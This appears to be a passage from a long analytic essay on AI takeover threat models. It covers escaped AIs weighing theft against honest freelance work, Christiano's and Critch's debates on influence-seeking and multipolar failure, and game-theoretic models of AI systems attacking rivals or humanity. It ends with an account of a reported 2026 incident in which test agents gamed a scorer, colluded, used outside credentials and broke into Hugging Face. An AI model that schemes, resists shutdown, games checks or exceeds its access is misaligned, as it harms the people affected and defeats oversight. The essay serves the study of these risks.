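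Five hours per project would mean 14,400 attempts in a month, and about 12,000 clients who paid nothing because the work wasn't good enough. A freelancer with that record would soon run out of clients, so an AI in hiding would have to keep inventing new freelancer identities. The index doesn't measure this, because its projects come with a client and a written brief. Brand and Burnham (2026) review the index and two similar tests in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* They expect better scores to go with real usefulness, but say the tasks are too well defined and self-contained for even high scores to show that AI could do a whole job.

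Some of the work looked better than it was. One client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture from an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen. A client who looked only at the picture might have paid. Human evaluators put GPT-5.5's success rate at 6.25%, but an automated judge built by the Center for AI Safety put it at 17.9%. An agent that sells through automated marketplaces could earn more than one would expect from the index, and some of the extra income would come from work that a careful client would reject.

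Project Vend, an experiment by the AI company Anthropic, covers some of what the index leaves out, because the agent had to run a business. In the first phase, a Claude model nicknamed Claudius ran a small shop in the company's office, and employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a heavy loss. Anthropic concluded that Claudius made too many mistakes to run the shop successfully and that the company would not hire it. For the second phase, Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs used newer models, rewrote the instructions and added tools, but did not train a model specially for shopkeeping. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports that the shop became profitable, although legal problems and manipulation by customers continued.

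Anthropic changed the models, instructions and tools together, so the experiment can't show how much each one helped. The agent also had premises, a legal owner and customers who worked for its maker, all of which an escaped AI lacks. Both phases used older models than the ones in the table, and the newer models might do much better. But the shop is a useful check on Bostrom's list, because office workers were getting the better of Claudius, which they couldn't have done to an AI with the social manipulation superpower.

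### Whether the lead is even

In 2008 Hanson doubted that a single measure of "smarts" could summarise the abilities of many different AIs, and the Remote Labor Index supports his doubt for freelance work. Agents do not fail more often on projects that take a professional longer. Current models can finish in minutes some digital art and coding that would take a person hours, but they struggle to transcribe music or test a fast-moving video game, which skilled people do quickly.

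Other evidence suggests that progress is fairly even within office work. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected over 60,000 evaluations in which experienced workers judged AI's performance on more than 6,000 text-based tasks from a United States government database of occupations. They found little sign of "crashing waves", sudden jumps in ability on a narrow set of tasks. AI was improving gradually on many tasks at once. This makes a sudden superpower in one kind of office work less likely, but the study covered only text tasks that language models can attempt. Many of the jobs in the Remote Labor Index need graphical software, which today's agents use badly.

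Breaking into computers may follow a different pattern from either. OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, which shows that agents can attack real targets. There is also reason to expect AI to improve faster at this than at pleasing clients. An attacker knows at once whether it has got in, while the failure of the automated judge shows how hard it is to check a floor plan or an animation without a skilled person. If Christiano is right that machine learning does best at goals people can measure quickly, AI systems should become good at breaking into computers before they become good at architecture. This is a prediction from his theory, and the gradual progress that Mertens and colleagues found in office work gives some reason to doubt that the difference will be large.

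An AI's success rate in hacking tests tends to overstate its chance of succeeding at theft. The tests often take place on practice networks that nobody is monitoring, and they usually count only whether the agent reached its target, while a thief must also get the money out and keep it. If an agent breaks into 60% of systems, gets the money out half of the times it breaks in, and avoids being traced in half of those cases, its overall chance of success is 15%. At that rate, an escaped AI attempting a $5 million theft would gain $750,000 on average. That is more than twice what 100 slow copies of Fable 5 would earn by honest work in a month, and about half of what the faster copies would earn.

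Bostrom's relative test also matters more for theft than for trade. A client who needs a floor plan doesn't mind if ten other AIs could have drawn it, although the competition will lower the price. A thief needs a weakness that the owner hasn't found, and the owner can use AI to look for weaknesses too. If both sides have equally good systems, an AI can become very skilled at hacking and still be able to steal very little, while the same improvement in its other skills keeps raising its income.

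## Whether anyone is planning the takeover

The calculations in the last two sections assume an AI that compares theft with honest work and chooses whichever pays better. Clippy and Sable can make such choices because each is trying to take over. No AI in the Production Web is planning a takeover, and its firms mostly obey the law, but these examples don't establish that AI systems with plans steal and those without plans trade.

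That conclusion confuses whether each AI system pursues goals with whether any system, or group of systems, intends to take control away from people. A steel company's software could plan ten years ahead to sell more steel without ever accounting for what all the steel companies together are doing to farmland.

### Goals without a plot

Clarke and Martin say that all seven of their scenarios involve highly agentic AI, including part 1 of *What Failure Looks Like*, whose systems a reader might imagine as passive. They doubt that AI without agency could take over, since by their definition it would be worse than people at making plans. If AI systems never formed large-scale goals, Clarke and Martin would expect disorganised breakdowns, or systems that tampered with their own reward signals without trying to seize resources.

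This counts against the view that the machines in gradual stories are passive. The Production Web's software negotiates, invests and upgrades itself. The DAOs in the fast version come closer to scheming. They run anonymous news sites that release true information when it will make companies more willing to deal with them, and they give many homeowners free cars and yachts to keep them from supporting regulation. These plans are deliberate, but for most of the story their aim is to get more business. Clarke and Martin are describing stories that other people wrote, so their remark shows how writers imagine these systems but can't settle what a real takeover would require.

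In *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking*, Carlsmith says that an AI that seeks a takeover must be able to plan and must search widely enough among possible plans to consider taking over. He also assumes that the attempt has a realistic chance of success from the AI's point of view. A purchasing system that only compares suppliers and prices might plan very well and still never consider a takeover.

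| | Someone intends the takeover | Nobody intends it |
|---|---|---|
| **AI systems pursue goals** | Clippy, Sable | Production Web, *What Failure Looks Like* part 1 |
| **AI systems have no goals of their own** | A person or state uses AI to seize power | Flash war |

People could also plan a takeover and carry it out with AI that has no goals of its own. Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, had no goals because the people who launched it supplied the plan. Someone with a much more capable tool could do the same on a larger scale, by lawful or illicit means. People might find it hard to tell such a human takeover from an AI takeover while it was happening.

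### Critch's agent-agnostic processes

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch explains how a catastrophe could happen without anyone intending it. He gives the example of a group walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if one person gets distracted, the others keep walking and that person catches up. It is also agent-agnostic, meaning that it doesn't much matter who does which job, because different people may be at the front choosing the path at different times. Critch adds that anyone who wants to keep one person away from the restaurant may find it easier to change the whole group's mind.

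Critch thinks competitive pressure to produce works in a similar way. Firms that automate slowly lose business to firms that automate quickly, so the economy keeps moving towards faster production whichever firm leads. He calls this a control loop, a mechanism that corrects departures from a course, as a thermostat does. The economy moves in this direction whether managers or engineers lose their jobs first, and whether banks automate themselves or firms stop using banks. Shutting down one company wouldn't help much, because its rivals would take over its customers.

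Critch's example of AI companies cutting back on safety fits the Production Web better than his example of the walking group. The walking group is slightly misleading because everyone in it wants to reach the restaurant, while nobody in the Production Web wants to use up the oxygen. Similarly, every AI company might prefer a world in which all of them were careful, but any company that holds to its standards alone falls behind.

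Critch describes the same disaster in two ways but doesn't recommend treating the process itself as an agent. He compares the two descriptions to describing a human body through chemistry or through biology. In the first, many agents each played a part, so the remedy is to give them all a strong preference for keeping people alive and in charge. In the second, competition gradually excluded people, so the remedy is to reduce competitive pressure and find ways for rivals to cooperate. He thinks both remedies are useful and arguably necessary.

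Critch's story may depend on a stronger control loop than really exists. One reader who otherwise admired the post objected that it assumes a large part of the economy always makes the most efficient change. Big companies can stay inefficient for years, and customers can refuse to deal with a firm that sacks everyone. Another reader replied that the biggest problems do involve agency and that the post distracts people from them.

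### Who decides to obey the law

Whether a catastrophe comes from a planner or a market process affects its economic route, because a planner chooses whether to break a rule, while a market rewards whatever the rules and their enforcement allow.

Suppose that a hypothetical factory can save $2 million a year by dumping its waste in a river, that the fine is $5 million, and that inspectors catch 20% of dumpers each year. Fines average $1 million a year, so the factory gains $1 million a year by dumping and can cut its prices and expand. This can happen without anyone deciding to break the law. A waste-management program might find the method by trial and error, and other firms might buy the program because its users have low costs. If inspectors caught 60% of dumpers, fines would average $3 million a year, more than dumping saves, and the firms using the program would shrink.

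An AI that is planning a takeover might refuse to dump waste even when dumping is profitable, because an inspection of the factory might uncover something worse. Or it might commit a crime with a ruinous penalty because it expects to be in control before the case reaches court. Clippy reasons like this when it robs the games company, expecting that no one will notice for a week.

Better enforcement should push an unplanned process towards the lawful route, but it might only lead a planner to hide its activities better or wait longer. An unplanned process can also weaken enforcement, as when countries in the Production Web relax their rules to attract firms. So an economy without any schemers can stay within the law because the law has been relaxed, or start breaking it because nobody can prosecute.

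### Christiano's two parts compared

The two parts of Christiano's *What failure looks like* differ mainly in what the AI systems are trying to do. Both describe a slow takeoff in which people have deployed many AI systems throughout the economy. In Part I, the systems pursue the measurable targets that people set. In Part II, some of them try to gain influence, whatever job they appear to be doing.

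Christiano explains how people could build influence-seeking systems by accident. Training keeps whatever scores well, and a system that wants influence will score well because doing a job well is a good way to get people to rely on it. Christiano doesn't know how often this would happen. Many goals would give a system a reason to seek influence, while its developers intend only one specific goal, so influence-seekers could be common. But training changes a system gradually, so it might learn roughly the right goal before it was sophisticated enough for influence-seeking to improve its score. On balance, he finds it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default.

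Influence-seeking behavior would also be hard to remove. If people give more responsibility to systems that seem nice, then seeming nice becomes the best way to get responsibility. People could build automated monitors to catch systems that only seem nice, but they would have to train the monitors too, and some of the monitors might also seek influence.

At first, influence-seekers behave like good employees. They provide services that make money for themselves and their owners, and give policy advice sensible enough that people ask for more. A few go wrong early. An automated company might run off with the money, or a law enforcement system might start seizing resources and resist attempts to shut it down. People deal with these small failures, and if they do it well, they may never see a medium-sized one that frightens them into doing more.

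Once so much depends on automation that society couldn't recover if many systems failed together, influence-seekers have more to gain from controlling what is left after a disaster than from continuing to cooperate. Christiano expects the disaster to start during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few systems misbehave, the disruption puts others into situations unlike those they were trained on, and more of them fail.

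| | Part I | Part II |
|---|---|---|
| **Early income** | Useful services | Useful services |
| **What ends the good behaviour** | Manipulation and theft raise the measured target more than service does | People can no longer recover from a mass failure |
| **How quickly it ends** | Gradually, perhaps with no clear turning point | Suddenly, probably in a crisis |
| **Relation to the law** | Drifts into extortion and theft | Mostly lawful until the crisis, and possibly throughout |

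The comparison suggests that whether a system steals or trades doesn't depend simply on whether it is planning a takeover. The systems in both parts begin by earning money, and those without a hidden aim may start stealing first, because they take whatever raises their score. An influence-seeker has a reason to obey the law more closely than its rivals while people can switch it off. Christiano even allows for a "bloodless" version in which influence-seekers operate legally to the end. In a related example, military leaders learn they have lost control only when they issue an order and nothing happens.

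It isn't clear that anyone in Part II plans the takeover as a whole. Each system may decide separately that the moment has come, much as people may start looting in a blackout without having agreed to. Clarke and Martin note that systems that have similar goals or are good at cooperating could pool their resources and take control earlier. Even without this, both expect AI systems to take control sooner in Part II than in Part I, because the Part II systems don't need to keep the world looking good to people.

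The comparison isn't perfect, because the two parts differ in more than planning. The world of Part II also has all the problems of Part I, and Christiano says there is no clear line between a system whose target has stopped making sense and one that never cared about the target. Someone watching an automated company steal its customers' money couldn't tell which kind of system was running it.

### Could an aligned firm join the Production Web?

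Christiano was also the main critic of Critch's account. In the comments under Critch's post, he argued that competition couldn't explain the disaster by itself. A firm whose AI systems want what its shareholders want would still automate completely, trade with the other automated firms and produce as efficiently as they do. So competition explains why firms produce and invest so much, but not why the proceeds stop reaching the owners.

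He asked Critch why an aligned chief executive wouldn't explain to the board where things were heading, and why, if food and oxygen were running out, systems that could keep factories supplied with electricity would fail to keep people supplied with air. He concluded that the firms in the story must be misaligned in the ordinary way, and that the researchers who could best prevent the story were those working on making each AI system do what its user wants. The researcher Vanessa Kosoy had made much the same objection.

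Critch first replied that Christiano treated alignment as something a system either has or lacks, when it comes in degrees. Small shortfalls can compound, since 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. If each automated decision preserves 99.99% of what people wanted, half of it is gone after about 7,000 decisions. This assumes that errors build up and nobody corrects them, so much depends on whether people keep checking.

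In Critch's account, a company's automated chief executive at first meets the board regularly to confirm that it is doing what they want. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells it to hold fewer. It warns that its decisions will match their wishes less closely, and they tell it to go ahead anyway. Each board wishes the others would stop cutting back on meetings, but they can't reach an agreement, partly because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.

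Christiano answered that this chief executive is a textbook case of misalignment, because it keeps the board happy from one decision to the next while moving further from what the board wants. An assistant that takes your property and won't return it when you ask is misaligned, even if you could have prevented this by checking on it every day. Another commenter suggested that Critch and Christiano disagreed about how much work the checking would take. On this view, Critch had a point if a small team could do it in a couple of days, since the system would then be only slightly misaligned, and Christiano had a point if it took a large part of the effort that went into training the system.

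The exchange between Christiano and Critch also bears on legality, though neither says so. Shareholders can't usually withdraw a company's money on demand, but they can replace its directors. It would be illegal for software to hide the accounts or block their votes, so if the firms resist their owners as Christiano describes, the Production Web stops following the lawful route at that point. If the boards approve every step, as Critch describes, the firms may never break the law. Critch's version therefore fits the lawful route better, but it requires a great many boards to keep approving something they understand and dislike.

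### How much it costs to keep people

Critch and Christiano also disagreed about how much caring about people slows a firm's growth. Critch expects firms with no purpose except growth to beat firms that also want, say, people to have good relationships with their children. Christiano thinks they would win very slowly. He estimates that if everyone else saves 99% of their income and you save 95%, your share of the world will have fallen by about half by the time the economy is 10,000 times larger.

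His estimate may even be too pessimistic. If everyone earns the same return and income compounds continuously, your share falls by only about a third. But on the same assumptions, an owner who saved 80% of their income would keep about 17% of the original share, and one who saved half would keep about 1%. So the argument depends on how much of the owners' income goes to looking after people.

Critch accepts that the cost of supporting people is tiny in the long run, but he worries about the early period before much growth, when people are still expensive to support. In a later discussion, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt put the cost of feeding everyone at about 1% of world output, and a critic answered that maintaining current living standards would take something like 100%. Both figures are compatible with Critch's worry. Today's standard of living would cost all of today's output but only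 1% of the output of an economy a hundred times larger, so firms that neglect people have their biggest advantage before that growth happens.

Critch also described how neglect might spread. In his example, two rival cultures both want to preserve human values, but a group that cares only about efficient business emerges inside one of them. The change is too subtle to make their leaders meet and agree on limits. The group makes its culture richer and more threatening, so the rival culture tolerates a similar group to keep up. Christiano asked why such people would beat others who cared about human flourishing but invested just as hard. Critch answered that the easiest way to invest would often be to copy the efficient group or buy into it, and that groups with a single simple aim find it easier to cooperate.

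Christiano didn't see why production-minded firms would cooperate against their owners' interests. An American manufacturer that gave its methods to Chinese competitors would lose money, while charging for them would benefit Americans. Critch replied that automated firms might negotiate so well that two monopolies could agree to charge each other less. They didn't resolve the disagreement. Christiano's argument seems stronger to me, since Critch never gave a detailed example of such firms cooperating against their owners' interests.

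Shulman objected that a handful of governments had enough economic power to force everyone else to slow down. In 2021 the United States, its NATO allies and Japan had a combined GDP of more than $40 trillion, and China had more than $14 trillion, out of a world total of more than $130 trillion. These governments already regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons much less serious than human extinction, and honest AI advisers would tell them that extinction was coming. He thought that aligning each AI reasonably well with its user would remove most of the risk, unless AI let tiny firms or countries match the great powers before those powers could act.

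Critch put the chance of a competitive race between cultures ending in human extinction this century at 10% or more, and the chance of a single AI taking over at about 3% at most. Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on alignment research, thought the race scenario was plausible only if people failed both to align AI and to coordinate. Critch agreed. They still differed over which failure researchers should work on first, which depends partly on how many people are already working on each.

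### The same argument over *Gradual Disempowerment*

"Gradual Disempowerment", by Kulveit and colleagues, reopened the dispute in 2025 by arguing that people could lose control even if each AI did what its developers intended. In a LessWrong comment, Greenblatt doubted this and cited Christiano's and Kosoy's objections to Critch. He expected people to ask their AI systems what a proposed way of running society would lead to. If the answer was that people would lose all power, he thought they would choose something else, if only out of self-interest. He later marked down his own comment because he hadn't read the paper in detail, but one of the paper's authors defended the comment because it raised an obvious objection that they hadn't directly addressed.

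That author replied that people might see the trap and still walk into it if getting everyone to cooperate was too hard. Another defender of the paper said that a company that took days to consult its human managers would be committing "organizational suicide" once AI could simulate the same meeting in seconds. He proposed a simplified contest between two groups. One tells its AI to make the group as powerful as possible by the end of the week. The other gives the same instruction but adds that its human members must stay in charge, and loses because of that condition.

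Greenblatt asked why only one group could survive, and whether the cautious group would lose ground once or every week. A group that loses half its power once keeps the other half, but a group that loses 1% of its remaining power every week has about 59% left after a year and less than 1% after nine years. Greenblatt expects something like the single loss, and thinks this is probably where they disagree.

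Kulveit's side also questioned whose wishes the AI systems would follow. Companies and governments develop and deploy most AI, and they already constrain the people who nominally run them. A chief executive, for example, gets money and status but has little freedom to act against what the company needs to grow. AI systems aligned to such institutions could keep them going after they had stopped serving people. The law could protect this process, as in one reply's example of a polite, law-abiding assistant that tells its user that avoiding disempowerment would require massive government reform, refuses to help destabilise the government because that would be illegal, and offers mental health advice instead.

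The researcher Steven Byrnes thought both sides had a point. An AI that satisfies people's wishes may not make those wishes wiser, and some problems can be solved only if almost everyone is sensible. If half the relevant officials let their AI systems negotiate an end to a dangerous race and the other half think the idea is stupid, the race continues.

A corrigible AI acts as an extension of its user and doesn't resist correction. In a discussion of the paper, John Wentworth suggested that making AI corrigible would solve gradual disempowerment almost by definition. A coauthor replied with a story about monkeys who live in a valuable forest beside a human city. Some of the monkeys have loyal human representatives, but the representatives can't earn as much as people who work only for themselves, and developers and the city government keep bidding for the land or taxing it. Even the monkeys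 with investments eventually have to sell, and then they go broke paying rent. This happens although nobody robs the monkeys and their representatives never betray them. The coauthor was unsure about the conclusion, which depends on whether problems of cooperation get easier or harder to solve as everyone becomes more intelligent.

Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) rates gradual disempowerment as about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He also questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad in itself, because people are often selfish and incompetent, and an aligned AI that made better decisions could give them more control over how their lives went. By contrast, Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* treats it as the baseline outcome if nothing more dramatic goes wrong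 first, even if developers succeed in aligning AI with its users. In a 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper *Gradual Disempowerment*, said that governments would probably keep the most capable systems for themselves and prevent citizens from having AI that could organise an effective protest, which might leave citizens with AI that is perfectly loyal but too weak to help them.

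The objection that an aligned firm would still pay its shareholders is strongest for people who own shares. Greenblatt said that a typical person shouldn't find his argument reassuring, because he was claiming only that some people would keep control and could cheaply keep everyone else alive. Some critics of the paper suggest that everyone could own a share of the economy through index funds, which hold small stakes in many companies, or that states could tax AI and distribute the money. A commenter on Davidson's post doubted that a fund could track such a radically changing economy. A fund that holds today's listed companies would miss any wealth that went to private firms or to companies that don't exist yet, so its owners could fall behind even if every company in the fund paid them everything it owed.

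## How many AI systems there are

Owning shares in AI-run firms is useful only while those firms respect ownership. In the multipolar stories they mostly do, possibly because there are many AI systems. A single dominant AI answers to nobody, but an AI with many equals has rivals that could catch it stealing and may want laws against theft to protect themselves. It also has to compete for customers by producing things they want.

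### Would AI systems want property law?

Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky's opponent in the 2008 debate, argued in 2009 that shared law matters more than shared values. In a passage quoted in the Foresight Institute's *Prefer Law To Values*, he compares living among vastly more capable robots to choosing a country to retire to. Retired people have few skills to offer, so they mostly need their neighbours to respect their property. Hanson thought people could live on their savings in a "comfortable if not central place" if the robots kept the peace with them using the same law they used among themselves.

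AI systems would need laws protecting property and contracts in order to trade with each other. An AI-run mine can't sell ore on credit unless it expects the AI-run steelworks to pay. People would own shares in both firms, hold their debt, and own the land under their factories, so seizing everything people owned would disrupt trade between the firms. It would also set a precedent that threatened the smallest AI-run firms, which would be the weakest owners once people had lost their property.

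A group can enforce property law strictly among its members and deny it to outsiders. European settlers in North America bought, sold and went to court over land they had taken from the people living there. Human owners would be easy to tell from AI-run firms, so a rule that dispossessed only humans might not worry even the smallest AI-run firm. Seizing human property would also become less disruptive as people's share of the economy shrank. Even a law that treated people and AI-run firms equally would let the firms outbid people for land and food, so people would be safe only while their savings lasted.

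In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) use game theory to argue that present law is likely to trap humans and AI systems in a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does, even though a conflict would badly harm both. Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the basic private-law rights that corporations have. People and AI systems could then make many small trades that benefit both, and either side would lose its future trades if it attacked.

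Whether the prospect of future trade keeps an AI from attacking people depends on how much that trade is worth. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI could gain 100 by seizing people's property, or 5 a month by trading with them. If there is a 1% chance each month that the trading will end for some other reason, the AI can expect 500 from it in total, so it does better by trading. If the monthly chance is 10%, it can expect only 50, so it does better by attacking. It also does better by attacking if the chance is 1% but trading brings in only 0.5 a month. Yudkowsky expects something like this once AI systems have little use for human work. The AI's trade with other AI systems needn't shrink in this way, so rights could go on protecting AI systems from one another long after they had stopped protecting people, unless the AI systems also punished attacks on people.

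### Rivals as police

Rivals have good reasons to look for wrongdoing. If an AI-run bank stole from its customers, competing banks could win those customers by exposing it, and their own AI systems might spot the theft before the police did. In *The Polarity Problem*, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein describe a punishment that doesn't need a court. If each AI has a comparative advantage in producing something, the victim of a failed attack may refuse to trade with its attacker.

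Refusing to trade with a thief works as punishment because the victim has something to withhold. People whose work nobody needs would have to rely on other AI systems to refuse trade on their behalf. A firm that stopped buying from a thief would pay more for its supplies while its rivals went on buying, so each firm would prefer to leave the punishment to others.

Rivals may also act against a company that has done nothing wrong. In *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, the first company with human-level AI can't get rich quickly, because it has to refine physical products, find components, run trials and win regulators' approval. Its competitors lobby vigorously to hold it back, and its lead doesn't last long. This is a good reason to doubt that one company would quickly buy its way to power. But if competitors lobby as hard against an honest company as they would against a dishonest one,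 their lobbying gives it no reason to stay honest.

Competition rewards output because a firm with a hundred rivals can't easily overcharge, so it has to make more or make it more cheaply, as the Production Web's firms do. But having more firms also makes it more likely that one will find a profitable way to break the rules. If each firm has a 2% chance of finding one in a given year, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 18% with ten firms and 87% with a hundred. The others must then decide whether to report the method or copy it, and those that wait for a court to rule may lose their customers first.

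The number of governments matters too. In Critch's version 1c, countries relax their rules to attract firms, which a single world government would not have to do however many firms there were.

### When one AI can eliminate the rest

There will be many powerful AI systems only if the first one doesn't eliminate the others. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model this as a race between attack and defence. They define an attack as any action that permanently disempowers an opponent who has not prepared a defence. The model uses these quantities:

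- Lag time (LT) is how long after the first AI the second one begins its takeoff.
- Takeoff time (TT) is how long each AI needs before it is free to act and able to plan an attack or a defence. The model assumes that it is the same for both.
- Attack time (AT) is how long it takes to plan and carry out an attack.
- Defence time (DT) is how long it takes to plan and carry out a defence.

Counting from the start of the first AI's takeoff, its attack is ready after TT + AT, and the second AI's defence is ready after LT + TT + DT. The first AI wins if its attack comes sooner. Takeoff time appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves

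AT < LT + DT

If the inequality holds, one AI survives, and otherwise at least two do. Takeoff speed makes no difference by itself, which supports Critch's decision to treat speed and polarity separately. The inequality favours the attacker because the defender has to make up for its late start.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein then treat the three remaining times (lag, attack and defence) as uncertain. If the average lag is 60 units of time, the average attack time is 6 and the average defence time is 3, one AI almost certainly ends up alone. If the average lag is 15 and the average attack time is 30, with the same defence time, the chance is about 0.3%.

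One provisional argument is that the first AI will have the advantage. If an attacker and a defender each have the resources to find one weakness in a computer system, they will probably find different ones, and the attack will succeed. The defender does better when it has the resources to find nearly all the weaknesses. The first AI's lead over the next should be shorter if many companies are developing similar AI, and longer if AI ability tends to grow in unpredictable jumps.

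An AI that could win might still choose not to attack. In a more elaborate version of the model, the first AI compares its average result from attacking with the result of leaving the other alone, much as the earlier AI compares stealing with working. Suppose it values victory at 100, peace at 40 and a failed attack at 30. It should attack if its chance of winning is above about 14%. If trade sanctions lower the value of a failed attack to -20, the chance must be above 50%.

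The more rivals an AI has, the less likely it is to defeat them all. In one of Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's examples, the attacker is at least 92% sure of defeating its only opponent. If it had nine opponents and an independent 92% chance against each, its chance of defeating all nine would be about 47%. An AI facing sanctions would then not attack, because it needs a better than 50% chance of winning, but an AI that needs only a 14% chance still would. In this example, having more opponents prevents the attack only if the attacker also has something to lose.

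Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein add that an AI is less likely to attack if it doesn't know whether it is first. A rival may already be preparing to attack it, so it does better to spend its time on defence.

There is a tentative case that several surviving AI systems would be safer for people than one. If each new AI has a 10% chance of sharing human values, a single winner gives people a 10% chance of a good outcome, while a large population would almost certainly include some AI systems on people's side. People could also gain influence by joining a coalition, as small countries do. The main exception is a world of constant conflict between AI systems, in which people could die as bystanders.

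But the model only includes attacks by one AI on another, so a balance that prevents those attacks doesn't necessarily protect people, who might need far longer than any AI to prepare a defence. The friendly 10% might have to risk a war with the other 90% to protect people.

### Fights and alliances

A slow takeover gives more AI systems time to appear, and one argument is that it would therefore turn into a fight among them. If every AI wants to use the whole world for its own goal, an AI devoted to making paperclips and one devoted to making pencils can't both succeed. Each new AI then threatens all the others as well as people. Even an update to an existing AI can threaten the version it replaces if the update changes the system's goal. An AI that waits grows stronger but also faces more competitors.

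A calculation with invented numbers shows how this affects timing. Suppose an AI has a 1% chance of defeating humanity today, and this chance doubles every year. The number of AI systems, starting with this one, grows by half each year, and all of them have an equal chance in the fight that follows. After six years the AI has a 64% chance of defeating humanity, but there are about 11 systems, so its overall chance is 5.6%, which is still better than attacking today. If the two growth rates were swapped, its overall chance would fall by a quarter every year, and it should attack immediately, even at 1%.

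The AI systems with the poorest prospects have the most reason to hurry and no time to build a business. If there were many such systems, people would see a long series of failed attacks, sabotage, and AI systems informing on one another to win human trust. Whenever one AI came close to winning, the rest would have a reason to help people stop it. This would be hard to reconcile with a takeover by peaceful trade that hardly anyone resists.

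AI systems could avoid fighting by forming an alliance, but each would be tempted to betray it. Suppose two AI systems would get 50 each if both waited and 20 each if both attacked. If only one attacked, it would get 51 and its victim 10. Each does better by attacking, whatever the other does. However, attacking a partner who waits gains only one point, so if the attacker also lost two points' worth of trade, it would do better to wait. An AI that expected its partner to attack would still do better by attacking too, so the two would also need some reason to trust each other.

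The argument that AI systems would fight one another also depends on their having goals that leave nothing to share. A steel firm can sell more steel without destroying its competitor, and the three DAOs in Critch's flash economy divide the Earth among themselves without fighting. But people live on the planet they divide. If AI systems can enforce agreements with one another, they can also agree to act against people.

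### When many systems act as one

Similar systems may find it easiest to reach such agreements. *Homogeneity vs heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios* (2020), by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, argues that the AI systems in use at any time are likely to be much alike, partly because organisations copy one another's methods. They would therefore probably all be aligned or all be misaligned. Misaligned systems with similar goals could wait for the best moment and turn on people together, with no earlier failed attempt to warn people.

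One commenter replied that people are also built alike and still fail to cooperate. Even identical systems can come into conflict if each is trying to get resources for itself. The commenter also expected companies to fine-tune the same model for different jobs, which could give the systems different goals. Hubinger thought that once a system was general enough, fine-tuning would mostly determine which task it did and would not change whether it was aligned.

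A commenter asked why deceptive systems would save their deception for a takeover, since one of them might trick a chief executive into handing over all the company's money. Another answered that the chief executive would try to get the money back or have the AI shut down, so the theft would make sense only if the AI could quickly spend the money on something lasting, such as lobbying for legal rights that would prevent a shutdown or building a copy of itself in North Korea. The first commenter still expected such thefts by default, because people deceive one another all the time without waiting until they can take over the world.

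The number of AI-run firms is a poor guide to the number of independent decision-makers. If ten separately owned banks use the same model and one bank's system decides that a fraud is worth the risk, the other nine may well decide the same. The systems would also be poor at policing one another, since a system that judges a transaction acceptable is unlikely to report a copy of itself for making it.

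### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, roughly 700 AI agents that were supposed to act separately worked together to break into the computers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, in which each agent had to exploit a particular software flaw and retrieve a hidden string of data as proof. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face came from this group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what happened from more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 records of individual agents' work.

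Money doesn't appear to have been the motive. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete in the intended way. According to Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, the agents developed a universal method of cheating within four hours, and the attack grew out of a longer effort to make the cheating look legitimate. The agents believed that the test's automated scorer would check how they had found the answer, and hoped to learn more about the scorer from Hugging Face. In fact, OpenAI's scorer made no such check. METR used AI to classify the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour of recruitment, allowing for several motives per agent. The investigators did not have time to check the results in detail.

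| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts at the tasks | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software they were supposed to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

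The AI agents in the Hugging Face incident bargained little, which may surprise anyone who expects AI systems to cooperate mainly by making deals. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents dividing up the work and offering their expertise in exchange for help. METR found some explicit trades of this kind, but they made up a very small part of the activity. Most agents gave away what they had discovered, and some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that could only help others.

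The agents developed something like property law. They named owners for shared resources, asked others to "hold" while they worked, and allowed vetoes. When one file's owner stopped responding, another agent worried about breaking the rule that only the owner could change it. It looked for a precedent, announced a countdown, and replaced the file only when nobody objected. After an agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages cryptographically. They didn't always follow these rules, and one agent allowed only about 40 seconds for a veto on a risky plan.

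While the agents were following these rules, they were breaking into a company that had no say in the rules. One agent obtained credentials for an outside cloud service, noted that the message board did not forbid using them, and so considered itself free to see what they gave access to. Hanson's argument doesn't rule out this outcome, in which AI systems keep a law among themselves but don't apply it to anyone else. It happened over a few days in one unusual test, so it shows that AI systems can behave this way but not how common it would be.

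The agents did little to police one another. Of the 533 that had been on the message board for some hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in. A few refused because they considered it unethical, and according to OpenAI some took destructive action to stop others from transferring private data. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, but went ahead after another posted permission and a six-minute deadline. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the break-in until 20 July, more than a week after it began.

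The swarm was also less orderly than some accounts suggest. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) describes "a sprawling hierarchy" with a boss who assigned jobs. METR estimates that this boss agent sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work traceable to it. It wasn't a main coordinator of the attack on Hugging Face, and agents sometimes ignored requests to pause or interfered with one another.

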